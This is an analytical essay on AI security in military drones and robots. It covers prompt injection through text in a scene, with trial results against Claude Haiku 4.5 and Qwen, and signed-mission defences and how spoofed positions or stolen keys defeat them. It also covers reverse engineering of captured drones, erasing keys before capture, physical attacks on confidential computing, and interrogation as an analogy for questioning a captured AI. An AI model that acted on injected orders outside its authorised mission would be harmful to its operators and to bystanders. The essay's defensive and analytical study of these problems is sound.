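Gao and colleagues' program, AttnLocate, finds the passage that led a model to take an action and blocks the action if whoever supplied the passage lacks the authority for it. To find the passage, it uses the model's *attention* weights, which measure how strongly each part of the input influenced each part of the output. In tests on software agents, it caught 93.4% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. If one decision in a hundred resulted from an attack, those rates would produce about seven false alarms for every attack it caught, which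 on a battlefield could stop a unit more often than the enemy does.

### Keeping orders out of the model's hands

A stronger approach is to assume that some hostile text will get through and to limit what it can do. Gao and colleagues describe one family of designs in which a planner receives only the operator's order and writes the steps in advance, while a separate component handles the untrusted material.

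For scout 417, the plan might be to photograph the bridge every minute until dawn, count the vehicles and radio the total. A second model would look at the photographs and could return only a number. A sentence painted on the road might corrupt the number, but it could not add a step that sends the drone behind enemy lines. The fixed plan also makes the scout less flexible. If the bridge collapsed and traffic moved to a ford, the scout would keep monitoring the bridge unless its plan had allowed for that.

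Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, put the limit outside the model altogether. The operator approves a structured mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and an expiry time, and signs it with a secret key so that the robot can detect any change. The model may propose whatever it likes. Ordinary software then compares each proposed action with the signed mission, while a separate check decides whether the action is physically safe:

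*execute = authorised AND safe*

The program also records where each piece of information came from. It may use text from a camera as information about the world, but only the operator or a supervisor can change the destination.

A safety check alone would miss many forged orders. A drone can fly smoothly to the wrong field without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit. Chepuri and Srivastava built eleven unauthorised actions that looked harmless in this way. A safety check passed all eleven, but the combined system blocked them and allowed seven legitimate actions.

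They then attacked two models in 120 trials each. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 trials and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B in 86, and the program blocked all 109. The attacks changed the same fields that the program compares with the mission, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The paper calls the results preliminary. The useful finding is that the defence held equally well for a model that resisted most attacks and for one that gave way to most of them.

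The program enforces whatever the operator signed, including mistakes. During testing it let a robot return to base when its battery wasn't low, because nobody had written the battery condition into the mission. A stolen signing key defeats it completely, and so does a false position. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a robot that miscalculates which room it is in can pass every check and act in the wrong place. An enemy could exploit this by spoofing satellite navigation, without sending the robot any instructions.

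Text in the scene could also cause harm while the AI instance stays within its mission's limits. Scout 417 is allowed to send reports, so if a painted sentence led it to falsely report that a bridge was empty, it would break no rule about actions. The danger is greater for an armed drone, because the more freedom its mission gives it to choose targets, the less a check on permitted areas and actions can catch.

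Burbano and colleagues object that requiring proof of identity suits only closed settings with a known list of trusted people. An army is closer to such a setting than a public street, because it already decides who may command whom. But a ground robot may need to heed a wounded soldier, an allied unit or a civilian who shouts at it to stop, and none of them will have a key to prove their identity.

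### Doubting an order

The German pilots over Kassel could check orders in ways that the models in these experiments could not. They could hear two controllers contradict each other, and a suspicious pilot could ask a question or compare an order with what he saw. Soldiers are also supposed to question an order that makes no sense, though many will not under fire.

There is some evidence that models reject suspicious text. When attacks failed in Samarakoon and colleagues' study, Gemini's explanation mentioned and dismissed the note in 29.6% of cases, Qwen's in 20.2% and GPT-4o's in 11.2%. In most of the other failures the explanation did not mention the note, so those cases are weak evidence of anything like doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no unauthorised plan in 97 of the 120 attacks by Chepuri and Srivastava, but in one set of ten trials it agreed to handle the wrong object every time.

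Noticing a problem did not always help. In one of the vehicle tests by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as a reason to move forward.

None of these experiments shows whether a model would ask its operator for clarification. Samarakoon and colleagues required every answer to contain an item, a basket and a list of steps, so their models could not ask questions. In the kitchen simulations, a robot falsely told that the refrigerator was faulty completed neither its own task nor the attacker's in nine out of ten runs. A soldier in that position would probably have reported the fault. AuthGuard-R can request clarification when it rejects an action, but the surrounding software does this, not the model, and the published trials did not measure how well it works.

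A unit that doubts an order can ask for confirmation only if it has a radio link, and a unit near the front may have none. If the link works, the reply needs authentication as much as the original order did. An enemy can also exploit a cautious unit by constantly giving it reasons to ask. If a drone hovers and waits for confirmation each time it sees a suspicious sign, an enemy can hold it in place by painting a few signs.

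## What does an opponent learn from captured drones and munitions?

To jam a drone or pose as its operator, an enemy has to know which frequencies it uses, how its receiver works and what its computer does when the link fails. Both sides in Ukraine learn much of this from machines that ran out of fuel, failed to explode or came down under jamming. Engineers take them apart to find weaknesses, and sometimes to build copies.

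### A Geran on the workbench

*Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, published by the Kyiv Independent in October 2026, describes how a laboratory under Ukraine's Defence Ministry studies recovered drones. The laboratory let reporters in on condition that they name neither the place nor its staff. The researchers identify a drone and document its basic features, then dismantle it, map its internal systems and trace the parts to their manufacturers. From this they work out what each part does in flight, and they help develop a countermeasure.

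Workmanship can also show how developed production is. One of the first Russian drones recovered in late 2022 carried a Canon camera still in its original casing, with the settings glued in place so that vibration wouldn't change them. A drone from a few months later had a Sony camera stripped down to its lens and wiring. The researchers check whether someone improvised a part and attached it to the airframe or the factory built the drone to carry it, because the latter suggests regular production. Some tail fins bear the letters "E" or "EE", which the researchers take to mean "experiment".

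Units closer to the front do a quicker version of the same work. At a workshop of the Ukrainian navy's 310th electronic-warfare regiment, a mechanic with the call sign Cleric first looks for a drone's control frequencies and passes them to the jamming teams, as he explained in Radio Svoboda's *Технології війни під мікроскопом*. His colleague Apache reads the software. The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone, takes him relatively little time because so many arrive, while reconnaissance drones take longer. To reach encrypted data, his team has to open up a circuit board, find the right contacts and sometimes guess a password.

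The team spent the longest on the Orlan, a reconnaissance drone. One of its boards can serve as either the drone's onboard computer or part of the ground station, depending on the settings, so each crashed Orlan also gave the Ukrainians a piece of the equipment that controls it. After studying the drones, the workshop repairs those that are not too badly damaged and sends them to Ukrainian units.

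### Four months against two

The laboratory's researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can make further modifications after two or three. Russia can therefore make one to three more changes while Ukraine develops one countermeasure. Some of these changes may not affect the countermeasure, since a new engine, for example, doesn't protect a radio from jamming. But the researchers describe the interval as a "window of opportunity" in which Russia can mass-produce whatever has worked. They attribute the difference in speed mainly to scale, because Russia probably has similar institutions several times the size of theirs.

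The laboratory often gets early warning of new hardware but cannot tell how important it will be. In 2025 it received an intact Geran-3, a jet-powered version of the Shahed, which had run out of fuel and landed in sand. The drone carried a camera and a mesh modem. The researchers understood what the modem did, but they could not tell from one aircraft whether or when Russia would fit it to thousands of others. About half a year later, the same hardware was appearing in large numbers.

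Earlier finds show why they could not simply assume that Russia would adopt every new part widely. In November 2023 Ukrainians recovered a Geran with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box, taped to its tail fin along with a portable power bank. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version of the device, according to CSIS. In September 2024 another Geran came down with a Starlink terminal on board, which never became standard equipment. Both were experiments from the same Russian plant, and nothing in the hardware showed which one Russia would adopt widely. A laboratory that worked on every odd part would waste much of its effort on experiments that Russia was about to drop. If it waited for proof, it would start months late. The mesh modem first appeared in summer 2025 and was in Gerans of every series by early 2026, so even an immediate start would have left little time.

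### Computers found, purposes inferred

Since 2025, investigators have repeatedly found the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, in Russian weapons. The module is made for robots and machine vision, costs a few hundred dollars, and can run a trained vision model inside a drone. A weapon that carries one could therefore recognise targets by itself, but the module can also handle video or help with navigation.

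In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published its examination of the V2U, a strike drone then in use on the Sumy front. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the service found a Jetson Orin in a Chinese minicomputer, a single GPS module, and a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that would let an operator fly the drone over the mobile network. The service stated as fact that the V2U could search for and select targets on its own, but only assumed that it navigated by image matching, partly because it had a single GPS module.

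Later specimens provided much stronger evidence of autonomy. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. A missing radio is better evidence than an added computer, because nobody can steer a drone that cannot receive commands. It does not show how well the drone chooses its targets, so analysts have to judge that from the drones' behavior in flight and the recovered software, which reportedly includes a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection program. The software also suggested that Russia was developing a cargo version.

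The evidence on the Shahed is more ambiguous. Khrystoforov (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* that an MS series drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025 contained an infrared camera, a Jetson Orin and a radio modem. Military intelligence concluded that the drone could match camera images against stored models and pick its own targets. However, it also carried equipment for sending video and receiving group commands, and all these parts would equally suit a drone whose operator watches the video and chooses the target.

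The service was more careful in August 2026, when it found the module in a new cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. It said the component "may indicate" the use of AI, according to Levytska's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*. The markings showed that the module was made in March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, so Russia obtained it well after Western export restrictions came into force.

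The best-preserved recent find is a Geran-5 of the K5-K variant, which landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field in autumn 2026. It carried Susanin, the image-matching system that Ukraine had already found in the Geran-4. In this drone the system consisted of a dual-band camera and a small Chinese computer that stored reference pictures of the route, according to UA.NEWS's *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured*. These pictures leave little doubt that the system was for navigation. Investigators had found a similar unit, called "Sosiska" (sausage), in another Russian drone, the Gerbera-2, where it was used to detect and track interceptors. The hardware was so similar that the two could be told apart mainly by what their software did.

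Wreckage can also cast doubt on a manufacturer's claims. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI features for its large Orion drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing that such features usually need. Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated help. However, Kronshtadt had put much of the advertised AI in the operator's workstation on the ground, and specialists cannot learn what that workstation does by examining a downed drone.

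### What Russia learned from the Hornet

Russia has done the same with the Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks far behind the front. The manufacturer does not publish its specifications. For Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, the main sources were Russian analyses of debris, which he chose so that his article would tell the Russians nothing new. They had already learned a good deal:

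- The drone weighs about 15 kilograms at take-off and has one camera facing forward and one facing down.
- Its guidance can lock onto a target from 300 to 500 metres and complete the dive alone, beyond the help of most jammers mounted on vehicles.
- Its video link uses frequencies that typical Russian drone detectors do not cover, although a portable spectrum analyser can pick them up.
- Its automatic dive sometimes misses because it fails to allow for small obstacles.

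Even a full understanding of the Hornet's control channel may not help an opponent much. The channel uses the same bands as the Russian army's mass-market handheld radios, so its weak signal is hard to pick out from their traffic. Russian engineers know the frequencies, but jamming them may also block the radios of Russian units nearby. Russian analysts judge that the best defence is another drone that rams or shoots down the Hornet, and that nets over the roads don't work.

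Some of the investigators' conclusions were wrong or rest on thin evidence. They estimated the Hornet's range at 130 to 145 kilometres, but Ukraine has used it up to 160 kilometres from the front. They also found no extra shielding around the satellite-navigation antenna. The receiver may serve mainly to detect spoofing while the cameras and inertial sensors do the navigating, but the shielding could just as well have been left out to save money.

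In 2026 Russian forces captured a Hornet AI drone and took it apart. *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, published by Euromaidan Press, claims that they got the hardware without the software that makes it effective. A drone that finishes its attack without a radio link must carry its guidance software on board, so the claim can only mean that the Russians could not read the software or that the drone had erased it. Euromaidan Press offers no evidence for either, and a Ukrainian outlet has reason to play down the loss. Little is public about what Russian laboratories have learned from captured Western missiles.

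### From capture to copy

An opponent can also copy a captured machine. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone, with little visible damage. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control link, forcing the drone onto autopilot, and then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran as if returning to base. American officials blamed the loss on a malfunction.

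The dispute has never been settled in public. American military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which an attacker cannot fabricate, and an aircraft of this class would normally have inertial navigation too. But an attacker can bypass the encryption by relaying genuine signals, and may also be able to jam the encrypted signals in the hope that the receiver falls back on civilian ones. Todd Humphreys's 2012 test does not settle the dispute, because his target relied on civilian GPS.

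How the drone came down made no difference to copying it. Iran later exhibited flying-wing drones of much the same shape. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed from Syria, and Israeli officials described it as a copy of the RQ-170. The shape is easier to copy than the sensors or the resistance to radar, and there is no good public evidence that Iran reproduced either of those.

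American officials have said that engineers developed the LUCAS (Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), a strike drone with the same triangular layout as Iran's Shahed, by studying a Shahed that US forces had obtained. The United States first used the LUCAS in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. CSIS notes that the Shahed's Iranian engine is itself a reverse-engineered copy of a German one. Russia's second Geran plant replaced that engine with Chinese copies of the same German design.

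All these copies reproduce airframes and engines, whose shape and materials an engineer can measure. The Shahed was especially suitable for copying because it is simple and cheap, and manufacturers could replace its electronics with parts available on the market.

### Closed chips and missing countermeasures

Russian manufacturers scratch the markings off some of their chips. On the K5-K, they tried to hide the labels on American signal processors and Japanese inertial modules, and the Defence Ministry's laboratory has antenna chips with their markings scratched off too. The researchers believe this is meant to protect the supply chains that carry Western electronics past sanctions. One of them told The Kyiv Independent that a chip can still be identified without its label, but that this takes an investigation with special equipment instead of a glance.

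Other parts stay closed even when everyone knows what they are. Reconstructing a Russian system can take months or years. Some components are nearly impossible to decipher without the manufacturer's proprietary information, which manufacturers often refuse to share. (Designers can also build devices that erase or lock their contents when someone opens them.)

Analyzing a captured part can take a long time and may not produce a cheap countermeasure. The laboratory's researchers suspected that a recently recovered magnetometer would help keep a drone on course under jamming, but they would not commit themselves until they had finished their tests. Even if they are right, they would still have no cheap way to defeat the sensor, because it measures the Earth's magnetic field, which no satellite jammer affects.

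### Has anyone exploited a captured model?

The closest public case is the Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July 2026, in which Russia used autonomous Molniya drones. Some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Their Jetson modules were unencrypted, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images loaded for navigation, and they examined code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack, apparently including propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted.

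The published accounts mention only images and code, but a drone that recognises objects on board has to store its model's weights there, so the investigators probably had the trained model too. A list of target types alone tells defenders what to cover and what to build decoys of. With the weights, defenders could also run the model on photographs of their own petrol stations to see which ones it would attack and what paint or netting would fool it. No public report shows that Ukraine or Russia has done this with a captured model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because a force that found such a weakness would want to keep it secret.

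Russian truck crews have tried to fool Ukrainian drones by guesswork. In 2026 they began painting their vehicles in zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the Hornet's recognition software, and nothing suggests that the pattern came from a captured model. Humphreys told RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the paint may work briefly because the striped trucks no longer look like the training images. Ukraine would then have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Photographs already show one truck in black and white swirls. With a working copy of the Hornet's model, the Russians could test each new pattern on a computer before painting a truck.

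## Can a machine destroy or lock its secrets before the enemy reads them?

Ukrainian experts could read the data on the computers of the Russian drones that came down intact in July 2026 because it was unencrypted. Russia could have encrypted the data or built the drones to erase it. American forces learned how hard it is to destroy secrets before capture when they lost a ship in 1968 and an aircraft in 2001. The official reviews of those losses explain why some secrets are more likely than others to stay secret after capture.

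### USS Pueblo, 1968

On 23 January 1968 North Korean forces seized USS Pueblo, a US Navy ship that was intercepting radio and radar signals off Wonsan. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) counts 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment on board. The ship had no system for destroying them quickly, according to DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*.

The National Security Agency's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* reconstructs the loss after North Korea released the crew. The crew had 20 to 40 minutes to destroy documents and equipment, but most of the destruction did not start until the North Koreans opened fire. They burned papers in two or three trash cans. When the weighted bags ran out, they stuffed documents into laundry bags and mattress covers, but they threw only one bag overboard. Men with a few fire axes and sledgehammers attacked the electronics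 in a cramped compartment. Their blows wrecked the front panels, which jammed the equipment in its racks and kept the men from reaching the parts inside.

The NSA estimated that North Korea got 50% to 80% of the documents and that the crew had made only about 5% of the equipment unusable. Disabling that 5% did little to protect its secrets, because the North Koreans also captured spare parts and maintenance manuals.

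The ship carried four types of cipher machine. The NSA judged that their loss posed a zero to minimal threat to American communications, since an enemy who understands a machine still needs its keys. The day after the capture, the Navy told everyone who shared the ship's main January keys to stop using them. The bigger problem was old keys from November and December 1967, which the crew should already have destroyed. The post office had been unable to deliver the list authorising their destruction and had returned it to the sender. Anyone who had recorded American traffic in those months, as the Soviet Union probably had, could now use the keys to decrypt it.

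Another official evaluation, quoted by DVIDS, called the probable loss of the machines' design an intelligence coup "without parallel in modern history". The NSA's reassurance also depended on the enemy having no other source of keys. But John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had begun selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967, and he and his recruits kept doing so until 1985. If the Soviets obtained Pueblo's machines, they may well have had the keys to use with them.

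Issuing new keys could not undo the loss of the papers, which showed which foreign signals the United States could read. The NSA feared that North Korea and its allies might keep changing their communications for ten years in response. Much of the material was unrelated to the patrol. The ship had kept nearly three weeks of messages from an intelligence broadcast that covered the whole region, including the war in Vietnam.

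### The EP-3 on Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with an American EP-3E, an aircraft that collects radio and radar signals. The pilot regained control and landed at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later. The crew stayed on board for another 26 minutes.

The U.S. Navy and NSA's secret review of the incident, *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, became public with The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The reviewers concluded that the crew had enough time to throw every sensitive item out of the aircraft. The crew got rid of about 95% of the keys and codebooks, but most of the sensitive equipment and papers for intercepting communications stayed on board.

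The reviewers mainly blamed a lack of training. Only one of the 24 people on board had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight. The officer responsible for the communications-intercept material expected the aircraft to come down in the sea, so kept the material on board. A laptop with advanced signal-analysis software was left undamaged in the galley. Someone threw another computer to the floor, but when a laboratory repeated this, the hard drive survived. China eventually returned both machines with their drives shattered, and the reviewers believed it had copied the contents first.

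Haste also did harm. The crew collected the pilots' emergency checklists for destruction along with the classified papers while the pilots were struggling to control the aircraft. Someone battered equipment with the metal box that held the keys, and it sprang open and scattered them. According to CBS News, a separate investigation found no fault with the crew, but it too recommended regular drills.

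China gained less than this suggests. The reviewers rated the damage to American codes as low and the damage to tactical listening as medium, meaning that the United States could recover with concerted effort. Engineers had designed the cipher machines assuming that an enemy would one day capture one. Sixteen stayed on the aircraft, but the crew had used a built-in function to overwrite the keys inside them. Within 15 hours the United States had also replaced all the communications keys that China might have recovered from torn paper. Replacing the worldwide key for military GPS took 11 days because 250,000 users needed the new one. During that time China could in principle have used the old key to spoof military receivers, though nobody noticed any anomalies.

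The listening equipment had no such fallback. The rules required the crew to protect or destroy it. The reviewers wanted designers to assume that the enemy would get this equipment too, and they suggested encrypting the laptops.

### Erasing a key instead of a disk

Encryption turns the crew's problem into a much smaller one. If *k* is a key, *E* the encryption and *D* the decryption, a device stores only

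*s = E(k, data)*

and recovers *data = D(k, s)* when it needs it. With a 128-bit key, an enemy who has *s* but not *k* would face about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

A large model's weights might fill 50 gigabytes. Overwriting them at one gigabyte a second would take 50 seconds, and flash storage may still hold copies that the overwriting missed. If the storage is encrypted, a chip can instead overwrite the 16-byte key almost instantly. Without the key, the enemy can't read anything else in storage, even if it is all intact.

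The device also needs to detect tampering. A switch can detect an open lid, and a mesh of fine wires around the circuit board breaks if someone drills through it. Temperature sensors can detect an attacker chilling the memory chips to make them hold their contents longer. The attacker may also try to cut the power before the device can react, so designers keep the key in memory that needs a small battery to hold its contents. Cutting the battery then erases the key too.

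### Where the key lives

A drone that must start up alone has to be able to retrieve its own key, because nobody is there to type in a password as a laptop's owner would.

A *secure chip* stores the key and uses or releases it only if the device has started the expected software. If the chip sends the key to the main processor over wires on the circuit board, an enemy with a cheap probe may be able to read it. Putting the secure part and the processor on the same piece of silicon removes those exposed wires, so an attacker needs a much better laboratory.

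A chip can also compute its key each time it starts instead of storing it. Tiny manufacturing differences make each memory cell tend to settle at 0 or at 1 when the power comes on. The resulting pattern differs between chips but stays nearly the same each time a given chip starts. Error-correcting software filters out the few cells that vary, and the chip computes its key from the rest. Engineers call this a *physically unclonable function*. An enemy who opens the chip while it is off finds no stored key, but once the chip is running, its key is as exposed as any other.

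Neither method helps much if the enemy can switch the captured unit on and let it unlock itself. For a similar problem, the EP-3 reviewers recommended that crews leave the paper keys at base and load keys from an electronic device that they could easily erase. A drone could likewise receive its key just before take-off and hold it only in battery-backed memory. But if that memory loses power in flight, even the drone's own side cannot restart it until they load the key again.

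### Explosives and booby traps

A one-way attack drone carries a warhead that can destroy its computer, but many of the most useful drones in Ukrainian laboratories are ones whose warheads failed to explode. A separate small charge next to the memory would help, but memory chips are small and tough, and a laboratory may be able to read one that survives on a broken board. In 2011 American commandos blew up a damaged stealth helicopter before leaving Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, and its tail survived almost whole.

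A charge that goes off when someone opens the case also endangers the technicians who service the drone and any civilian who finds it. International law restricts booby traps for this reason and bans some kinds. Such charges mostly delay a professional laboratory, because bomb-disposal specialists have to inspect each wreck first.

A captured machine can instead carry code that attacks the investigator's computer. In spring 2025 Russian social-media accounts claimed that some captured Ukrainian drones carried software that damaged the USB port of a connected computer or blocked attempts to reprogram the drone, and that it could reveal the position of anyone who flew the drone again. Nobody has confirmed these claims independently. Such code would work best against workshops near the front that hurry to reuse captured drones. A careful laboratory would copy the memory chip using an expendable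 computer.

### What American policy requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), last amended in December 2020. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2020), lists that version as current. The directive defines anti-tamper work as engineering intended to "prevent or delay exploitation" of a weapon's critical technology, so that it is harder for an enemy to copy, alter or counter the weapon.

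The directive lets protection vary by system. The armed services consider how harmful a loss would be and how exposed the system is, then choose measures that are worth their cost. A $500 drone may therefore get little protection, even though the enemy is almost certain to recover some. The same policy covers weapons that the United States sells abroad, and officials must confirm that the protection is in place before export. Evaluators independent of the weapon's programme must test the protection. The Air Force runs this work for the whole Department of Defense, according to a department list of such roles.

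The directive prescribes no particular techniques. It also does not mention AI models, so officials decide weapon by weapon whether a drone's trained weights count as critical technology.

### Weights must be readable to run

Encrypted storage protects a model while it is switched off. To compute an answer, the processor needs the unencrypted weights, and it constantly moves them in and out of memory, which also holds the instance's context. An enemy who captures scout 417 while it is running may be able to read both, however good its storage encryption is.

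Some data-centre processors use *confidential computing*, which encrypts whatever they write to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Its main purpose is to protect customers from whoever operates the machine. In 2025 university researchers in Europe and the United States showed that an attacker with physical access to the hardware can defeat several versions by inserting a small circuit board between the processor and its memory modules. The board for one attack, Battering RAM, cost about $50 and covertly redirected the processor's reads and writes to other parts of memory.

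Another attack, TEE.fail, used less than $1,000 of equipment to record encrypted traffic to newer memory. The encryption scrambled the same data at the same address the same way every time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. They needed a running machine and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that their protections were never meant to stop attackers with this kind of physical access.

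A captor has this kind of access, with no site owner who might catch him. Field units would be harder targets than those servers in some ways. Many small computers have their memory soldered on, so an attacker could not just slide a board in, and a unit that starts only approved software would not give the captor control of its operating system. These obstacles would delay a good laboratory, which might also ruin a few units. The attacks would recover nothing if the unit had already erased its key and lost power.

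The surest way to protect the weights is still to keep them in the rear, though jamming can then cut the unit off from its model.

### How sensitive the trigger should be

If the model does travel with the unit, its designers have to decide how readily it should erase its key. A rough expected cost per flight is

*cost = f × U + c × m × S*

Here *f* is the chance that a healthy unit erases itself by mistake, *U* is the unit's value, *c* is the chance of capture, *m* is the chance that erasure then fails or comes too late, and *S* is the value of the secrets. A more sensitive trigger lowers *m* but raises *f*, because a hard landing or a long radio silence can look like capture. If 1,000 scouts each fly once a day and one flight in 200 sets off a false alarm, the force loses the use of five healthy scouts a day.

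The formula treats every capture alike, which suits secrets that differ from unit to unit. All 1,000 scouts share the same weights, though, so the enemy needs erasure to fail only once. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* captures is

*1 − (1 − m)ⁿ*

If erasure fails in 5% of captures, the chance of at least one failure reaches 92% after 50 captures. With a 1% failure rate, it is still 39%. Good erasure can therefore protect one scout's orders fairly well, but it is unlikely to protect weights shared by the whole fleet through a long war. Keys are an intermediate case because the force can replace them, as the United States did after the EP-3 landed.

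The enemy can also set off the trigger on purpose. If scouts erase themselves after ten minutes without a radio link, ten minutes of jamming disables every scout in the area. Fake satellite navigation signals could set off a position-based trigger by making a scout over its own lines register a position behind the enemy's. A slow trigger avoids these losses but gives a captor time to move the scout into a shielded room while it is still running and its key is intact.

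The Pueblo's crew could not choose to forget how their cipher machines worked. North Korea held them for eleven months, and the NSA estimated that interrogating the technicians saved North Korea's experts three to six months of work on the machines. A scout can erase its secrets in an instant, but it is worse than a sailor at judging when to do so, because a switch under its lid responds the same way to a boarding party and a repair crew, which a sailor can usually tell apart.

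## What did captured soldiers reveal, and what could a captor get from an AI instance?

Erasure sometimes fails, and a captor who gets a unit running may be able to question the instance inside it. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States and Germany each ran special centres for questioning prisoners, and archives, transcripts and veterans' accounts record how they did it.

### Britain's hidden microphones

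In September 1939 Thomas Kendrick, an officer of the British intelligence service MI6, opened a unit in the Tower of London to eavesdrop on German prisoners. The unit soon moved to Trent Park, a country house in north London, and in 1941 it took over two more houses outside the city. The Secret Listeners' *Secret Houses* says more than 1,000 people worked at the three sites, which processed over 10,000 German prisoners. The unit's cover name was the Combined Services Detailed Interrogation Centre (CSDIC).

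From 1942, Trent Park held captured German generals. They kept personal servants, drank wine and boasted of how stupid the British were, according to the BBC's *The Nazi prisoners bugged by Germans*. About 100 German refugees listened to them through microphones hidden in their rooms. The British also placed cooperative prisoners among the generals to steer the conversation, according to HistoryNet's review of the historian Sönke Neitzel's edition of the transcripts.

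The most famous result concerned rockets. In March 1943 General von Thoma, whom the British had captured in November 1942, told another captured general, Crüwell, about large rockets he had seen at a test site. His remarks helped persuade British intelligence to take earlier reports from agents seriously. Aspects of History claims that such recordings led directly to the bombing of Peenemünde, the German rocket station on the Baltic coast, in August 1943. This overstates their role, because the British also had the agents' reports, and their reconnaissance aircraft had photographed rockets there by June.

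The Australian War Memorial's *Walls Have Ears* gives nearly 75,000 transcripts, while a more conservative count is nearly 17,000 listening reports. The two figures may measure different things.

### Fort Hunt and its stage sets

The American centre for German prisoners was at Fort Hunt in Virginia and was known only by its postal address, P.O. Box 1142. The National Park Service's *POWs and Intel at Fort Hunt in World War II* counts 3,451 prisoners from 1942 to July 1945. Richmond Public Library gives a figure of more than 4,000 up to November 1946, including about 500 scientists. According to EUCMH (2022), a military history site, it was the only American-run camp that secretly recorded prisoners' conversations.

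Interrogators there worked without violence, and several were Jewish refugees who knew Germany well. Northern Virginia Magazine's *The Hidden History of P.O. Box 1142* (2016) describes taking prisoners to lunch in Alexandria and to Washington to buy presents for their wives. On one trip the military police, who knew nothing of the programme, arrested the whole party in a shop. The camp also used fake Red Cross workers and men who posed as Russian agents, presumably because prisoners feared being sent to the Soviet Union.

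### Hanns Scharff's conversations

The Luftwaffe sent nearly all captured Allied airmen to its interrogation centre at Oberursel, near Frankfurt. Its best-known interrogator, Hanns Scharff, questioned more than 500 American and British fighter pilots. He took prisoners for walks, gave them cigarettes and left them alone with the American forces' newspaper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI gets an unexpected lesson from a former interrogator for the Nazis* (2016). He once let a captured American fly a German fighter.

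His friendliness supported a careful technique. According to CREST, a British centre for security research, he often began with a long, accurate story about the prisoner's own unit, so that silence seemed pointless. He made statements for the prisoner to confirm or correct instead of asking questions. When he heard something new, he acted as though he already knew it or it was unimportant.

In a well-known story, Scharff wanted to know why American fighters sometimes fired white tracer bullets. He remarked to a pilot that the Americans must be short of the chemical for red ones. The pilot corrected him, saying the white rounds warned a pilot that he was running out of ammunition. German pilots could use that knowledge in a fight. *The Scharff Technique* quotes the American colonel Hubert Zemke, who was certain that Scharff had got something out of him but said "I haven't the slightest idea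 what".

Psychologists have since tested the method. Pacific Standard's *The Nazi Interrogator Who Revealed the Value of Kindness* describes an experiment in which volunteers received 35 pieces of information about an invented terrorist plot. The interviewers already knew a dozen of them. The volunteers' pay depended on revealing enough to earn their release and no more. In experiments of this kind, Scharff's approach has generally drawn out more new information than direct questions, and the people interviewed have tended to underestimate how much they gave away. However, a volunteer on the telephone with some pay at stake is in a very different position from a prisoner of war.

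### How long the information stayed useful

A captured pilot's knowledge of the next day's mission was worthless two days later, and it often took longer than that to bring him to a specialised centre. Knowledge of weapons stayed useful much longer. The first V-2 rockets hit London in September 1944, 22 months after von Thoma's capture.

Information also lost value once the other side found out about the leak. The Americans could have changed their tracer loading in days if they had known Scharff understood it. His habit of hiding what interested him therefore helped him get information and also kept it useful.

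### The prisoners nobody expected

After Pearl Harbor, the American War Department also set up a centre for Japanese prisoners, Camp Tracy, in a former resort hotel in California, according to the writer Chaisson. It had few prisoners to choose from. Estimates of how many Japanese servicemen the Allies captured before Japan surrendered range from about 20,000 to 50,000, out of armed forces of several million. In its 1941 field code, the Japanese army told soldiers not to live to suffer the shame of capture.

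The Japanese army did not expect its men to be captured, so it saw little reason to train them to resist questioning. Many prisoners talked freely once their captors had fed them and treated their wounds. Some assumed they could never go home. Japanese soldiers also carried diaries and orders into battle, which Allied translators found very useful.

The lack of training was probably only part of the reason they talked. Allied airmen had instructions to give only their name, rank and number, and Scharff still learned a great deal from them. The Japanese doctrine also partly worked, since it left Allied interrogators short of prisoners for much of the war. But it left the army with no other safeguard when men were captured anyway.

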